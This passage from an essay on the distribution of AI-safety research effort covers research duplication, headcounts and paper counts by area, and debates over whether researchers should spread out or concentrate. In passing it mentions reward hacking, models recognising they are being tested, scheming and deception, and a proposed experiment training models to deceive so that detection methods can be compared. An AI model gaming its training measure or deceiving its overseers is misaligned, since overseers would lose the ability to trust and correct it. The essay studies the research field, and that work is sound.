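Individual programmers scored lower when they had more competitors, but the best score in the group was higher. Boudreau and colleagues think individuals scored lower because they tried less hard when they had a smaller chance of winning. The best score was higher because more attempts gave the group more chances of an unusually good answer.

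If each of 15 programmers has an independent 10% chance of solving a problem, there is a 79% chance that at least one succeeds. A group of 20 does better as long as each programmer still has more than a 7.6% chance. Ignoring cost, adding five people therefore helps unless their presence cuts everyone's chance by about a quarter or more.

Boudreau and colleagues expected bigger groups to help more on complex problems, which draw on several kinds of knowledge. When nobody knows which approach will work, an extra attempt is more likely to find something new, and an extra rival is less likely to be competing on the same approach. They found that the sizes of both effects depended on complexity.

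The study provides little evidence about how many teams a problem needs at the start. Going from 15 competitors to 20 is very different from going from one team to two, and a programmer risks far less time on a contest than a research team does on a project. The study also measured scores rather than effort.

### Duplication in machine learning

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have directly measured how often machine-learning teams duplicate one another's work. In the closest study, published in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Huang (2026) analysed 36,113 papers submitted between 2017 and 2025 to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Huang looked for simultaneous discoveries, in which several papers from the same period influence later research in similar ways and the breakthrough can't be credited to any one of them.

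Such a search is a poor measure of duplication because it misses any duplicate that nobody cited. Huang could also match only 77% of the submissions to citation records. Most of the missing papers had been rejected and never reposted, and one would expect to find work by scooped teams among them.

A "simultaneous discovery" can also come from a single team. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, a 2025 paper that used a similar method on physics papers, checked 80 heavily cited papers by hand and classed 64 as simultaneous discoveries. Of those, 34 were independent, and in the other 30 the same authors had spread their findings over several papers.

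*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared 1,136 human-written papers on automated research with proposals written by a language model, and found that the human papers were many times more likely to restate an approach or research plan from earlier literature. This does not show how much of the work was redundant, because a paper can reuse an approach to improve it.

Conferences already have the data for a better study. *AAAI-26 Dual Submissions* (2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 22,423 papers submitted to one AI conference at the same time, to catch authors who submitted overlapping papers. The same comparison between papers with no authors in common could reveal teams that reached the same result independently, much as the Protein Data Bank does.

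### What carries over to AI safety

Hill and Stein expect their results to hold in fields where researchers agree on which projects are important, finishing second carries a real penalty, and extra time leads to better work. Structural biology fits the first condition unusually well. In their survey, which did not include computer science, a project's importance raised the competition researchers expected more in structural biology than in any other field. AI-safety researchers disagree about which problems matter, so they may be less likely to race for exactly the same result. Teams working on a well-defined test or a widely discussed flaw in a model could still end up in a similar race.

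The penalty for coming second may be smaller in AI safety than in structural biology. A protein has one structure, so a second paper on it mostly confirms the first. Two methods of detecting deception may each catch lies that the other misses, so the second team would still have something new to publish. But AI-safety researchers could feel just as much pressure to hurry if they overestimate the penalty as badly as structural biologists do.

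Repair is likely to be less reliable in AI safety. Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025), a business-school magazine, that the archive shows the quality of every structure, even when the team never publishes a paper. Later teams can see which structures need more work. AI safety often has no agreed test of whether a method works, so a poor result could go unnoticed for much longer than three years.

Some repairs might take less work, though. Hill and Stein contrast protein structures with a survey of proteins from over 700 bird species, published in 1960. If its author had hurried and published only half of the survey, somebody else could have added the rest without redoing his work. A set of safety tests with too few questions is similar, because another team can write more. An experiment in which the model recognised that it was being tested is closer to a bad crystal, because the next team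 may have to start again.

AI researchers also share more of their work before publication than structural biologists do. In Hill and Stein's survey of structural biologists, 80% said they rarely or never circulated findings before a journal published them, which helps explain why so many teams were scooped at the last moment. Machine-learning researchers often post papers early, so a team may learn about a rival while it can still change its plans.

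Hill and Stein studied teams that had collected their data but not yet deposited a structure when a rival published. These teams took 1.4 years longer to deposit than teams scooped later, and used the time to add more structures and study what the protein does. So early news of a rival's result can help a team turn a duplicate into a different piece of work, though slowly. It cannot help with projects that AI companies keep private or that another team has only just begun.

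The COVID-19 result applies to AI safety if a quick fix reduces demand for a thorough one. For example, a filter that blocks dangerous answers might reduce demand for a method of removing dangerous knowledge from a model. If the two methods guard against different failures, the filter reduces the other method's value less, and teams have less reason to race. The 74% estimate is specific to vaccines in early 2020 and can't be used to work out how many more teams a safety problem needs.

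Results from contests apply best to tasks with a clear score, such as finding inputs that defeat a particular safeguard. Enlarging a contest helps less when judges cannot reliably recognise the best entry. Suppose the true quality of entries follows a bell curve and the judges choose the entry with the highest score. If the scores are exact, going from five entries to 20 raises the winner's expected quality by 0.70 standard deviations. If the judges' errors have twice the spread of true quality, the gain is only 0.32. If entrants can raise their scores without improving their methods, the winner of a larger contest may be the entry that best exploits the test.

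## How AI-safety researchers are spread across problems

To judge whether AI-safety researchers have crowded onto some problems and neglected others, we need to know which problems they work on now. Nobody keeps a register of them, so the available figures come from lists of organisations, conference papers and research agendas.

### Counting people

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) gives the most detailed headcount. In September 2025, McAleese estimated that about 600 people worked on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work, such as policy, governance and advocacy. These are full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one. His estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100, which suggests that non-technical work has grown from a quarter of the field to almost half, though he may have searched more thoroughly in 2025.

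McAleese used an AI search tool to find organisations, then visited their websites and estimated how many of their staff worked on safety. He put each organisation in one category. The table adds up his figures for the technical organisations that were still active.

| Category | Organisations | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 15 | 200 |
| Interpretability | 10 | 122 |
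| Evaluations | 3 | 100 |
| Safety of language models | 14 | 82 |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 3 | 29 |
| AI security | 5 | 21 |
| Control of untrusted AI systems | 2 | 11 |
| Systems of several AIs | 2 | 11 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 |
| Everything else | 9 | 30 |
| Total | 66 | 614 |

(He listed one organisation, Apart Research, twice, with 10 people and with 40. The table counts it once, with 40.)

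The categories are rough. A third of the people in the "miscellaneous" row could be working on interpretability, and the interpretability total would not include them. That total could also be too high, because all 40 people counted at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, are listed under interpretability. If half of them worked on something else, the total would drop from 122 to 102.

Of the 66 organisations in the table, 38 have five people or fewer, and together they employ about a fifth of the staff. Their small size could be a problem for approaches that need a critical mass of researchers, unless small groups with the same approach work together.

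The non-technical count covers more than governance research. Of its 489 people, about 223 work at organisations that McAleese labelled "governance", 161 at research organisations and 79 at advocacy groups. The largest employer is the EU's AI Office, with 50 people. Some of these numbers are too high. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where McAleese counted 25 people, commented that perhaps a quarter of its staff worked on governing the most powerful AI systems.

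McAleese's total is probably too low. An academic who works on technical safety pointed out that it counts people at AI-safety organisations and leaves out many others who do safety research in university departments and companies without calling it AI safety. McAleese agreed.

Nobody seems to have published a new headcount in 2026. Two online reference pages, Longterm Wiki and *Safety Research & Resources*, also put the field at about 1,100 people, but their figures appear to be McAleese's. He estimated that the technical workforce was growing by 21% a year, which would have brought it to about 750 by September 2026. He calculated this rate by counting each organisation at its 2025 size from the year it was founded, so the true rate may well be higher.

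### Counting papers

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro measured the field by its publications. They collected 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 at ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, and had a language model classify them by title and abstract. The model classified 2,182 as safety papers, meaning papers on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI systems. The paper counts in this table are calculated from the shares they report.

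| Area | Papers in 2020 | Share | Papers in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | 19 | 55.9% | about 417 | 32.5% |
| Robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling | 6 | 18% | about 770 | 60% |
| Agent foundations and alignment theory | 6 | 17.6% | about 8 | 0.6% |
| Other | 3 | 9% | about 90 | 7% |
| All safety papers | 34 | 100% | 1,282 | 100% |

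The early shares mean little because there were only 34 papers in 2020. Agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents and goals are, had six of them, or 18%. If three of those had appeared elsewhere, its share would have been about 10%. Theorists published about as many papers at these conferences in 2025 as in 2020, but their share fell to 0.6% because the total number of safety papers grew 38-fold. Interpretability's share also fell, even though its number of papers grew about 22-fold.

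The name "capability control" is misleading, because all 398 papers that Silva and Oduro put in that group over the six years are about alignment training. The rise from 18% to 60% therefore includes both research on attacking and defending models and research that many people would call alignment.

The classification is fairly reliable for papers already identified as safety research. A second language model, given the same instructions, put 85% of papers in the same group as the first model did. Deciding which papers count as safety research is harder. Roytburg and Miller had earlier classified papers from many of the same conferences, and only 27% of the papers they labelled "safety" were also labelled "safety" by Silva and Oduro's model. Most of the disagreement arose because Roytburg and Miller used a broader definition, which included the robustness of ordinary machine-learning systems.

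The number of papers on a problem is a poor guide to how many people work on it. The three evaluation organisations in McAleese's table employ 16% of the technical staff, but only 11 of the 2,182 papers Silva and Oduro collected (0.5%) are about testing for dangerous capabilities. Much of the evaluators' work probably appears in preprints and industry reports, which Silva and Oduro did not collect. They also left out the special conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where one would expect to find new tests. The mismatch is even clearer in governance, since technical governance and policy make up 1.3% of the safety papers, while non-technical work employs nearly half the people McAleese counted.

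The number of papers supports the suspicion that his technical headcount is too low. If each of the 1,282 safety papers in 2025 took half a year of one person's time, they would have occupied about 640 people for the full year. He found fewer technical staff than that, and some of them write no conference papers.

### Counting agendas

Arb Research's Shallow Review sorts technical work by research agenda, which its *Methodology* page defines loosely as a set of papers and organisations with similar methods, similar aims or the same leaders. The review covers about 70 agendas over the year to 30 November 2025. The reviewers searched for papers that mentioned AI safety, AI alignment or "steerability", and went through a year of forum posts and the publications of about 120 researchers.

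They left out policy, strategy, the misuse of AI, general capability tests and technical standards, and used only public information. They also admit that they mostly capture problems that someone can already write a paper about. Several people may therefore be working on a promising early-stage idea that has no entry.

The entries list about 770 outputs, some more than once. About 26% are on interpretability, 24% on evaluations and 8% on theory. Theory's share is far larger than the 0.6% that Silva and Oduro found at conferences, partly because the Shallow Review includes forum posts, where theorists often publish, and partly because its theory heading may be broader.

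The reviewers' estimate that more than 500 people work on adjusting companies' models is also hard to reconcile with McAleese's count of about 90 technical safety staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta combined. He left out most of the people who train commercial models to be helpful and harmless, which probably explains the gap. Including them could almost double the size of the technical field and would make alignment training its largest area by far.

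A large area can also contain many lines of work. The Shallow Review divides interpretability among 14 headings. The heading with the most outputs, 44, is sparse coding, which breaks a model's internal activity into simpler parts that people may be able to recognise. The teams behind those outputs could be repeating each other's work, checking it or building on it. Somebody would have to compare the projects to find out, as the Protein Data Bank lets researchers do for protein structures.

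A small research area is not necessarily neglected. Eight people might be far too few for agent foundations or more than it can use, depending on how much a ninth would add.

### How many people work on aligning superintelligence

In a June 2026 forum post, *PSA*, Nguyen and Barnett (2026) claimed that almost nobody was working on alignment. They wrote it quickly, after one of them met someone who assumed that a large fraction of the safety community was working directly on how to align superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people.

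Nguyen and Barnett listed the groups they knew of working directly on superintelligence, but did not count researchers. They named the Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical group; probably Sequent, announced the day before; parts of Google DeepMind; and some scattered individuals. The list ended with two question marks. They regarded most other safety work as indirect, including capability tests, policy, research on controlling untrusted models and much of the research on how misalignment arises. They later called their original title "unnecessarily provocative" and changed it to refer only to direct work on superintelligence. They also said they were not claiming that people had chosen badly.

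One commenter, apparently Paul Christiano, whose ideas the Alignment Research Center is pursuing, estimated that "a few hundred people" were doing direct alignment work, but did not say how he arrived at the number. He included research on supervising AI systems, how their training generalises and what goes on inside them, because he expected many of the lessons to carry over to more powerful systems. He agreed that the field was probably investing too little in methods that could work at any level of capability.

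Other commenters questioned Nguyen and Barnett's choice of which research to include in their list. The list included Google DeepMind's research on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can spot false claims. One commenter objected that debate will not keep working as AI becomes indefinitely more capable, so it is odd to include it and leave out similar research on present models. Another suggested the term "meta-alignment" for work meant to help someone else find a solution later, such as much interpretability research.

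The 2,182 papers in *Whose Safety?* give an idea of how much depends on the definition:

| What counts as alignment research | Papers, 2020–2025 | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations only | 37 | 1.7% |
| Also alignment training and methods of supervising capable AI | 567 | 26% |
| Also interpretability | 1,328 | 61% |

A narrow reading of McAleese's table gives a similar result. The organisations he listed under agent foundations or theoretical research have 12 people, about 2% of the technical total. This count leaves out the relevant staff at Google DeepMind, so the true number is higher, but it would still be small. "Almost nobody" is a fair description of how many people work on methods intended for AI of any capability, but not of how many work on alignment as most people use the term.

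### Who influences where people work

AI companies have the most direct influence on which problems researchers study, because they employ many of the researchers and control the largest models. In the discussion of *PSA*, one commenter argued that outside groups had lost influence as companies grew and shared less, since outsiders often cannot use the biggest models and can rarely train them. Outside researchers in that position have a reason to choose problems they can study on smaller or public models, even if other problems matter more.

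Silva and Oduro argue that companies also influence research through their safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities that should trigger extra safeguards. Most frameworks focus on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. But they seem to have had little effect on what researchers publish at conferences. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers were about controlling untrusted models, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. The frameworks may matter more for the tests that companies and government institutes run.

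The influence of funders is harder to assess. Only a few dozen people worldwide decide on grants for AI safety, so an opinion that most of them share could change what a good part of the field works on. But the headcounts don't record who pays each researcher, and the Shallow Review doesn't collate funding figures, so we can't tell how closely the distribution of researchers follows funders' preferences.

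Training fellowships strongly influence who enters the field. Newcomers spend a few months, usually, working on a project, often with an experienced researcher as a mentor. An estimated 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete technical research fellowships in 2026, about twice McAleese's estimate for the whole field. Many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. MATS, one of the best known, reports that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni went on to work in AI safety. Few fellows will find a mentor in an area with few experienced researchers, so fellowships probably help established areas grow faster than small ones.

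Longterm Wiki warns that this pipeline may be over-optimised, and the usual complaint is that it serves researchers at the expense of everyone else. In 2025 the field had more than 20 full-time fellowships, about three of them for people who did not want to do research. Yet a survey of 25 leaders in effective altruism, a movement with close ties to AI safety, found that they considered leadership, policy expertise and media engagement the most valuable skills to recruit. Someone who would be excellent at government work may fail to get a research fellowship and give up on the field. Those who do get one gain a credential that employers recognise, which also helps them get management and policy jobs.

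Some people who hire for these jobs argue for favouring researchers because a technical person can learn to manage a team, while a manager with no technical background will struggle to judge which research is worth doing. This argument is stronger for research managers than for lobbyists or press officers. The shortage of programmes outside technical research may also have eased. By April 2026 there were roughly 15 to 20 governance and policy fellowships, though they probably produce only a few hundred graduates a year, compared with 2,000 or more from technical research programmes.

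Conferences influence the choice of problem because researchers need publications to get jobs and grants. About 94% of the safety papers that Silva and Oduro examined in *Whose Safety?* measure their results with automated metrics, and about 1% study people. A researcher who can't test an idea on a benchmark may reasonably expect more trouble getting it accepted. Silva and Oduro looked only at accepted papers, though, so their data can't show whether reviewers reject such work or researchers seldom submit it.

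People also move because they change their minds about what will work. One commenter on *PSA* thought theoretical alignment was in a slump because researchers had expected human-level AI to require a deep theory of intelligence, then saw companies make rapid progress without one. One organisation's change of direction can have a large effect on a small area. McAleese's full table lists 18 people under agent foundations, ten of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose technical research he marks as having ended in 2024. He also lists the institute among the advocacy groups, with five people. It still has a very small alignment team, but it now works mainly to gain more time for somebody to solve alignment.

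## Whether AI-safety researchers should spread out or concentrate

AI-safety researchers have disputed all four premises of the argument for spreading out, mostly in forum posts and comments. Much of this writing dates from 2022 to 2024, so we can compare some of it with what has happened since.

### Researchers who do not "stack"

Adding people speeds up some research, but other research consists of steps that have to follow one another. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave a simple model of the difference in *A note about differential technological development* (Soares, 2022). In the model, aligning a highly capable AI takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that different people can work on at the same time. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years from start to finish.

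Twenty people would finish in 50 years and 40 people in 25, but even 4,000 people would need 25 years. Soares thought that observing how present systems behave is mostly parallel work, while theory is mostly serial because a field may have to train a new generation on half-right ideas before anyone finds better ones.

In 2023 he added that he had tried several ways of getting researchers to "stack", and none had worked. By this he meant that several people who can each lead research work in one direction and finish much sooner.

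One respondent blamed management, arguing that no large software project speeds up in proportion to its staff and that a good researcher should expect to fail at running teams many times before succeeding. Another explanation is that the field is at an early stage. When a commenter on Soares's note pointed out that engineers often work in parallel, as they did on wartime technology, the answer was that nobody yet knew what aligning an AI would involve, even in principle. Once somebody finds a framework, many engineers can help at once. A different commenter doubted that the field needs a complete theory. If rough methods are good enough for present systems, those systems could help researchers align slightly more capable ones, and so on, which might leave very little serial work.

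Whichever explanation is right, if researchers don't stack, that is a reason to spread out. By the first premise, extra people on one line of research add less and less, and Soares's experience suggests that they can add almost nothing. Suppose a theoretical project takes ten years, has a 5% chance of success, and gains nothing from extra people. Four people on the same project have a 5% chance of success. On four independent projects, they have a 19% chance that at least one succeeds, and 40 people on 40 such projects have an 87% chance. So his experience counts against large teams but not against a large field, provided there are enough separate ideas to work on. Soares wanted far more effort on neglected theory, but he was too pessimistic about it to want everyone working on it.

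Another reply to Soares compared research to drawing from a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few results are far better than the rest. Its writer had simulated this and found that the best result improved roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. How closely this holds depends on how heavy the tail is. If the value of results follows an exponential distribution, going from 10 attempts to 40 raises the expected best result by 46%. If the chance of a result better than x falls in proportion to x^(−1.25), a much heavier tail, the expected best result triples. Extra attempts then add nearly as much as the first ones did, although each may still need a minimum amount of time to produce a useful result.

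### Approaches that share an assumption

More attempts are most useful when they can fail independently, as the second premise requires. Krakovna based her 2017 portfolio argument on this point and listed the assumptions on which teams differed. Teams disagreed about whether future AI would resemble present systems, and about whether to define a safe goal directly or have the system learn it from data. Most assumed a single unified system, and few were working on AI made of many separate parts that could check one another.

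She also found gaps within single problems. Work on avoiding side effects needed more abstract theory. Work on reward hacking, in which a system games the measure it is trained to maximise, was nearly all abstract and needed more experiments.

Since then, the field has grown mainly on one side of her map. According to *Whose Safety?*, interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming (attacking models to find their weaknesses) made up 72% of safety papers at major conferences between 2020 and 2025. Researchers do all three on present models, so all three share the risk that future systems will be very different.

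Ryan Kidd, who helps run the MATS fellowship, gave a similar reason for running more projects in parallel. In *Parallelizing AI alignment research* (2023), he wanted research agendas with "decorrelated failure modes", so that whatever defeats one is unlikely to defeat the others. It is hard to measure whether agendas meet this standard. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares the possible failures of a sample of alignment techniques and recommends that researchers favour those least likely to fail when the leading ones do. But the comparison is theoretical and exploratory, and the paper calls for experiments to find out which failures the techniques actually share.

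### The charge of insularity

Researchers may also fail together because they know one another too well. In December 2025, Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argued that the field had built its own system of training, funding and publishing outside universities. As a result, the article said, research gathers in a few clusters instead of "spreading bets widely". (Transformer is an online publication on AI. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which is also one of the field's largest funders and had put more than $205 million into the area since January 2024.)

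Its main example was mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer AI models. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it misguided and attributed the surge to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Academic researchers on language processing complained that newcomers ignored mainstream conferences and kept rediscovering existing methods, which is wasteful duplication. AI companies also narrow the choice of projects. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that people avoid projects they don't expect the company to let them publish.

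Others have taken up the criticism in 2026. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues that found close networks, shared jargon and heavy reliance on reputation, and warned of a risk of "epistemic monoculture". It proposes that researchers publish their materials so that outsiders can check and challenge their claims. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, from April, criticises AI safety for traditionally shutting out the public, but it is more about winning political support than choosing research.

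There is good evidence that AI-safety researchers form a small circle. Even among published papers, *Whose Safety?* found that 97% of the 2,182 it counted appeared at conferences on machine learning or language processing, and only 63 at the three ethics conferences. It is harder to show that this narrows what researchers try. Interpretability may have grown because funders liked it, or because many people independently thought it looked promising. In the week the insularity article appeared, Google DeepMind said it was pulling back from some interpretability work, so at least one large group could move away from a fashionable line of research.

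A closed community can also make the wider field more varied. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe". People who depended on those academics for jobs might have dropped the subject. In Zollman's simulations, groups with fewer links between members took longer to abandon an unpopular hypothesis, and AI safety's separation from universities may have helped alignment research survive in the same way. Close ties inside the community reduce variety, since they help everyone hear the same opinion at once.

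The ties also save time. Alex Altair, who had recently been choosing people for a small research team, said it was far easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. This helps a team with a deadline, but if every team recruits this way, people with unfamiliar ideas will struggle to join one.

### Whether there are enough people to spread

The third premise is that the field has enough people to give each line of research a fair trial. In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Marius Hobbhahn (2023) thought the field was turning away far too many people, and estimated that there were between 2 and 20 capable applicants for every available place. The low figure covers people who could contribute within a month of being hired, and the high one covers those who would need up to six months and decent mentoring. He based these figures on his impressions of hiring and admitted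 that he was biased, having just founded Apollo Research.

He argued that new organisations would do the field very little harm even if more than half of them failed, because most of their staff would otherwise have done no safety work, and those who were needed elsewhere could move. He suggested funding groups of up to five people for a year at $100,000–300,000 per person, or at most $1.5 million per group.

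If he was right about opportunity cost, a planner should fund many more teams than if each one took researchers away from other safety projects. But the opportunity cost is higher if new teams need advice from experienced researchers, who are already at work. Kidd thought the field was mainly short of research leads, who can choose a problem and direct others. More assistants could speed up an existing project, but the field would need more leads to run more projects. He also thought that organisations lose focus when they outgrow their managers, so new leads should start their own small groups.

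Hobbhahn's reply to the general point was that people learn to lead by leading. He said a new group could spend its first year replicating or extending other people's work, and that many of the juniors he knew could already run a project for three to ten people. He and Kidd also disagreed about Redwood Research, a safety organisation that had grown quickly and then shrunk. Kidd thought this showed how hard it was to find research managers. Hobbhahn called Redwood a mostly successful experiment because it had trained many good researchers, wherever they worked afterwards.

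The field has since grown far more slowly than Hobbhahn wanted. He put it at 100–500 people and favoured tenfold growth every two years, which would have meant 1,000–5,000 people by September 2025. McAleese counted about 600 technical staff at that date. If each lead can direct only a fixed number of people, tenfold growth in two years would require every existing lead to train nine others, so the shortage Kidd described may explain part of the shortfall. Lack of money might explain it equally well. Applications to MATS grew about twentyfold in three years, so interest in the field did not run out, but that growth doesn't show how many applicants could have done useful research.

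### The case for concentration

In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), Leopold Aschenbrenner called for billion-dollar projects on scalable alignment, the problem of controlling AI systems whose work people can no longer check. OpenAI's team on this problem had about seven members at the time. Aschenbrenner compared the field to a few small grants for basic vaccine research when the world needed Operation Warp Speed, the American crash programme for COVID-19 vaccines.

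Critical mass and shared tools are both reasons to concentrate. Suppose a tool takes five researcher-years to build and saves each user a tenth of her time. It saves as much time as it took to build in one year if 50 people use it, and in ten years if only five do. Some tools are also too expensive for small groups. Transformer put the cost of training a leading model in 2025 at hundreds of millions of dollars, so work that requires training such a model has to be concentrated in a few companies. But researchers can share many smaller tools without joining the same organisation, and people working on different approaches can sometimes use the same ones.

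Short deadlines have been used to argue both for spreading out and for concentrating. Kidd took them as a reason to run more projects at once, and Aschenbrenner as a reason to put far more people on work that could succeed within about five years. The planner's rule is consistent with both, because as time runs out the planner funds more teams at once but drops any that can't finish. In Soares's model, research that takes 25 years has no value if dangerous AI arrives in ten. If there is a 20% chance that dangerous AI takes more than 25 years to arrive, the research keeps a fifth of the value it would have without a deadline, and perhaps a few people should start on it now.

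Some lines of research may be too weak to be worth anyone's time. Aschenbrenner was "really, really skeptical" that MIRI's abstract work on decision theory would help, and he doubted that interpretability could reverse-engineer advanced models in time. Soares raised a different objection in a 2022 post about how various plans miss the hard parts of alignment. He expected a system's abilities to generalise suddenly while its good behaviour did not, and he thought researchers were neglecting this problem.

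These two critics disagree about which lines of research are weak. Aschenbrenner expected progress from experiments on real models and little from theory, whereas Soares thought the field lacked theory most. If the field dropped every line of research that some respected researcher considers hopeless, it would have very little left. Aschenbrenner did not ask for that, and wrote that he was glad all of the work was happening.

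In an invented example, ten teams study present models. There is a 70% chance that their results will carry over to future systems, and if they do, each team has an independent 20% chance of success. Any one team therefore has a 14% chance of success, and there is a 62% chance that at least one of the ten succeeds. Moving one team to a theoretical line that doesn't depend on future systems resembling present ones raises the overall chance of success if that line has more than about a 5% chance. With only two teams, the theoretical line would need a 13% chance. Even the ten-team field shouldn't staff a line with a 1% chance while its other teams have these odds.

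### The charge of choosing easy problems

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (26 December 2024), John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued that the field was growing in the wrong direction. He compared most safety researchers to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

His explanation was mainly about who stays. Alice spends several months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check. She sees that she is making no progress and moves to governance. Bob works on debate between AI systems, gets some small results, and keeps his funding. After many such cases, the field fills with people who, like Bob, work on problems that yield small results, whether or not those problems matter.

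The effect can be large. Suppose 50 newcomers start on a hard problem and 50 on an easy one, and each year 80% of those on the hard problem leave, compared with 20% of those on the easy one. After two years, 2 people remain on the hard problem and 32 on the easy one. This can happen even if nobody prefers easy problems. It would also happen if the hard problem were hopeless and everyone who left was right to do so, so finding most researchers on tractable problems is not evidence of a mistake. Wentworth accepted that easy problems could in principle be the right ones to work on, but assumed they weren't.

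He also thought that people avoid problems they see no way to start on, and that companies adopt whichever theory of safety lets them keep racing. He blamed the recruitment of undergraduates through effective-altruism clubs. He argued that the field should instead look for people with roughly the technical knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist and give them their own community, largely separate from the present one.

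Readers who reviewed Wentworth's post about a year later were still divided. One wrote that much of what he criticised was people rightly prioritising tractable problems, and that he was wrong about the technical backgrounds of MATS fellows. Another found his account of recruitment insightful but thought that people with good research taste could do excellent work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the hardest problem.

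Tractability matters when choosing a problem. If a team has a 50% chance of solving an easy problem worth 10, its expected value is 5. If it has a 2% chance of solving a hard problem worth 100, its expected value is 2. At these odds, the hard problem is the better choice only if the easy one is worth less than 4. Wentworth thinks most of the easy problems are worth close to nothing for humanity's survival, because solving them doesn't help align superintelligence. His critics think some of the results will carry over to superintelligence.

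They also value the feedback from testing ideas on real models, which can let a researcher discard a bad idea within weeks, while a theorist may follow a mistake for years. One commenter on Soares's note wrote that people reason badly from first principles when reality doesn't correct them. Another writer, replying to Wentworth, recalled that specialists in language processing had long dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern-matchers, and that several papers that now look decisive drew little attention at first. In the same discussion, someone who was apparently Wentworth agreed that interpretability might be on track to solve the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have.

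Feedback is less useful when it comes from the wrong measure. In a 2022 exchange about whether the field should have 10,000 researchers, one critic of rapid growth predicted that most of them would optimise for proxies, as psychologists had done with statistical significance. He also argued that a large community tends to enforce a consensus, so it may explore less than a small one. The person he was answering had imagined hundreds of small organisations, which would be harder to make conform. The critic replied that many new groups already existed, but nearly all their agendas were at least five years old.

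*Whose Safety?* found heavy use of automated metrics, which gives some support to the worry about proxies. But a researcher can use an automated metric to study an important problem, and the theorists who avoid metrics may have no reliable sign of progress.

### Personal fit

The fourth premise, that people can do useful work on the lines they move to, depends on personal fit, which is how much more someone can contribute to one line than to another because of her skills, temperament and circumstances. The newcomer who could add 0.9 percentage points on a popular approach or 1.2 on an obscure one should join the popular one if she is more than a third better at it than at the obscure one.

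Researchers disagree about what makes someone a good fit for a line of research. Wentworth stressed years of technical study, which give people more tools to apply to unfamiliar problems. Others who discussed his argument thought that creativity and a willingness to stay confused for years mattered more. Hobbhahn pointed out that people with families or established careers are seldom willing to live on short grants as independent researchers, so they can join a neglected line only if an organisation working on it offers them a job.

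If fit comes mostly from training, choosing work by fit will tend to reproduce the present division of labour, because people become good at whatever their mentors study. Kidd thought that newcomers could learn a mentor's way of thinking without deferring to it, and gave examples of MATS fellows who had published criticisms of their mentors' agendas. But criticising an agenda is easier than starting a different one, and someone who has just spent two years learning interpretability has a reason to stay in that field.

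### Evidence that would settle the factual disputes

The disagreement is partly about aims. People who want a method that works for AI of any capability will value some projects differently from people who mainly want to keep the next few generations of systems safe. Most of the remaining disagreement is about facts that researchers could investigate.

Someone could investigate why Soares's researchers didn't stack by comparing how long similar projects took with teams of different sizes. If management was the cause, teams with experienced managers should get faster as they grow, even in theoretical work. If the cause was that the field was at an early stage, adding people should speed up well-defined work, such as building evaluations, but do little for theory, whoever the manager is.

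Researchers could measure how often detection methods fail together by training models to deceive in known ways and running several methods on all of them. If two methods each miss 20% of the lies and fail independently, about 4% of the lies will go undetected. If the methods tend to miss the same lies, as many as 20% could go undetected. The results would show which current methods complement each other, although methods that fail separately on today's models might fail together on later ones.

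A grant lottery could test Hobbhahn's claim about unused talent. Krakovna suggested in 2017 that funders might reject weak proposals and then choose among the rest at random. They could later compare what the winners and losers achieved. To distinguish a 20% rate of useful results from a 10% rate, they would need about 200 proposals in each group, so they would probably have to combine several rounds. They would also learn how many of the losers found other safety work, which determines the opportunity cost.

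Wentworth's charge depends on whether results on tractable problems last. Researchers could check this by testing safety methods published several years ago on the newest models. If most still work, or led to methods that do, researchers working on tractable problems have been making progress. If most fail, his case is stronger, though some of the failed methods may have taught researchers what to try next.

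On the criticism that the field is insular, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes ways to measure how separate two research communities are, such as the share of collaborations that stay inside one community and the number of collaborations needed to link an author in one to an author in the other. These measures show who works with whom. Testing whether insularity narrows research would also require checking whether teams with few ties to the field's main funders and organisations choose different approaches, and whether those approaches fail in different cases.

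## How to divide effort between alignment, governance and work close to capabilities

The argument for spreading out applies when any one of several lines of research might solve the problem, as with two methods of detecting deception. It may not apply to alignment and governance, because a method for making AI safe protects nobody if companies don't use it, and a law requiring safe AI achieves little if nobody knows how to build it.

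### Substitutes and complements

Two kinds of work are substitutes if success at either one is enough. They are complements if the field has to succeed at both.

Suppose a field has ten teams. If n of them do technical work, they have a 1 − 0.8^n chance of finding a method that keeps AI systems safe, which is 20% for a single team. If m of them work on governance, they have a 1 − 0.9^m chance of getting the right rules passed and enforced, which is 10% for a single team. The two groups succeed or fail independently of each other.

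| Technical teams | Governance teams | Chance of success if either is enough | Chance of success if both are necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 89.3% | 0% |
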